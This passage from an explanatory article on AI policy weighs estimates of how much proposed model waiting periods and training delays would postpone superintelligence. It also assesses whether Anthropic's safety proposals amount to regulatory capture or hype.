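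The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate how long the waiting period would delay superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
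| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
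| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |

Gould and Bostock explain that the waits don't gain more time because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year, well short of the year or two Amodei hopes for. In the estimates for the longer wait, Lifland also generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements.

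The two sets of estimates come from the same model, so they don't confirm each other. That model describes a takeoff, in which AI quickly advances far beyond human ability, so the figures are of little use if a shortage of computing power or new ideas becoming harder to find prevents one. Lifland says the uncertainty around the longer wait is high.

Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, losing six weeks would halve it. This argument fits poorly with Lifland's estimate. If the delay sets Anthropic's progress back by only a few days, it should also have little effect on the company's lead, although a product that depends on the postponed training run could still arrive weeks late.

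### Hype and regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when a company bends regulation to its own advantage, for example by encouraging rules that its competitors can't afford to follow. Albergotti (2025) disagreed with Sacks in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, and judged from long experience of covering companies that Clark and Amodei were sincere. China's state-run *Global Times* made a charge similar to Sacks's after the September essay, calling Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "regulatory monopolies".

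Some of Amodei's proposals are hard to explain as regulatory capture. According to thezvi, Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas and says that following a federal law shouldn't protect an AI company from being sued. A company mainly seeking protection would want the opposite on both points. The waiting period would also apply to Anthropic and would give rivals a chance to catch up with whichever company had the best model.

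The charge is more convincing for other policies. Audits and embedded evaluators would be a heavier burden for a small frontier company than for Anthropic, which already has some in place. Amodei also supports export controls that restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. He has security reasons for supporting them, but they would also help American companies commercially.

The accusation of hype is that talk of danger makes a product sound powerful, which attracts customers and investors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software engineer's blog, bases this accusation on the timing of Anthropic's announcements. The company's shares began trading on 19 November, after it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Eleven days later, Amodei announced the delay to the training run as a safety measure.

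But in its October share filing, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, as a risk to the business. It also released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before the listing. The company held back the general release of some newer models, but most of what it sold that autumn arrived on time.

Anthropic's share price doesn't settle whether investors saw the delay as a serious cost. The shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, which suggests investors didn't, but index funds had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes. Six days earlier, when Axios reported the employees' fears, the shares fell below their offering price in premarket trading. IBTimes UK mentions the fall but doesn't claim that the Axios report caused it.

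Several facts are hard to explain if the alarm is only marketing. Most participants in the 2025 interviews ranked automated research among the worst risks, even though they were anonymous and Anthropic's offering was more than a year away. Coxon gave up his shares shortly before a record offering. The filing is evidence that a delay took place, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk, and Tech Trenches accepts this. Amodei says Anthropic also held Mythos back from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead.

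OpenAI also made sacrifices when it slowed the release of Astra, stopped training its best models and published figures that could help competitors. Some of these measures also protected the company, since another attack on an outside business could have led to lawsuits or new restrictions. The motives are probably mixed. A company can sincerely fear its technology, choose precautions its business can withstand and still benefit from looking responsible.

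The commentator Liron Shapira accepts that Anthropic's staff are genuinely worried, but argues that by building AI anyway they make it acceptable for anyone to do so. Amodei's defence is a "race to the top", in which a leading company that behaves well attracts the best staff and pushes its rivals to copy its practices. He admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. thezvi thinks even the best current practice is inadequate. If so, getting rivals to copy it would not justify speeding up the field.

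Outsiders also can't confirm most of what the companies say they are giving up. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run, and that the company decides when its security is good enough. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety and which as capabilities.

Embedded evaluators could check such things, and Anthropic says it is giving six METR staff employee-like access. But thezvi writes that companies have not given evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Mother Jones reports that access still depends on company policy, although lawmakers are slowly working towards requiring independent audits.
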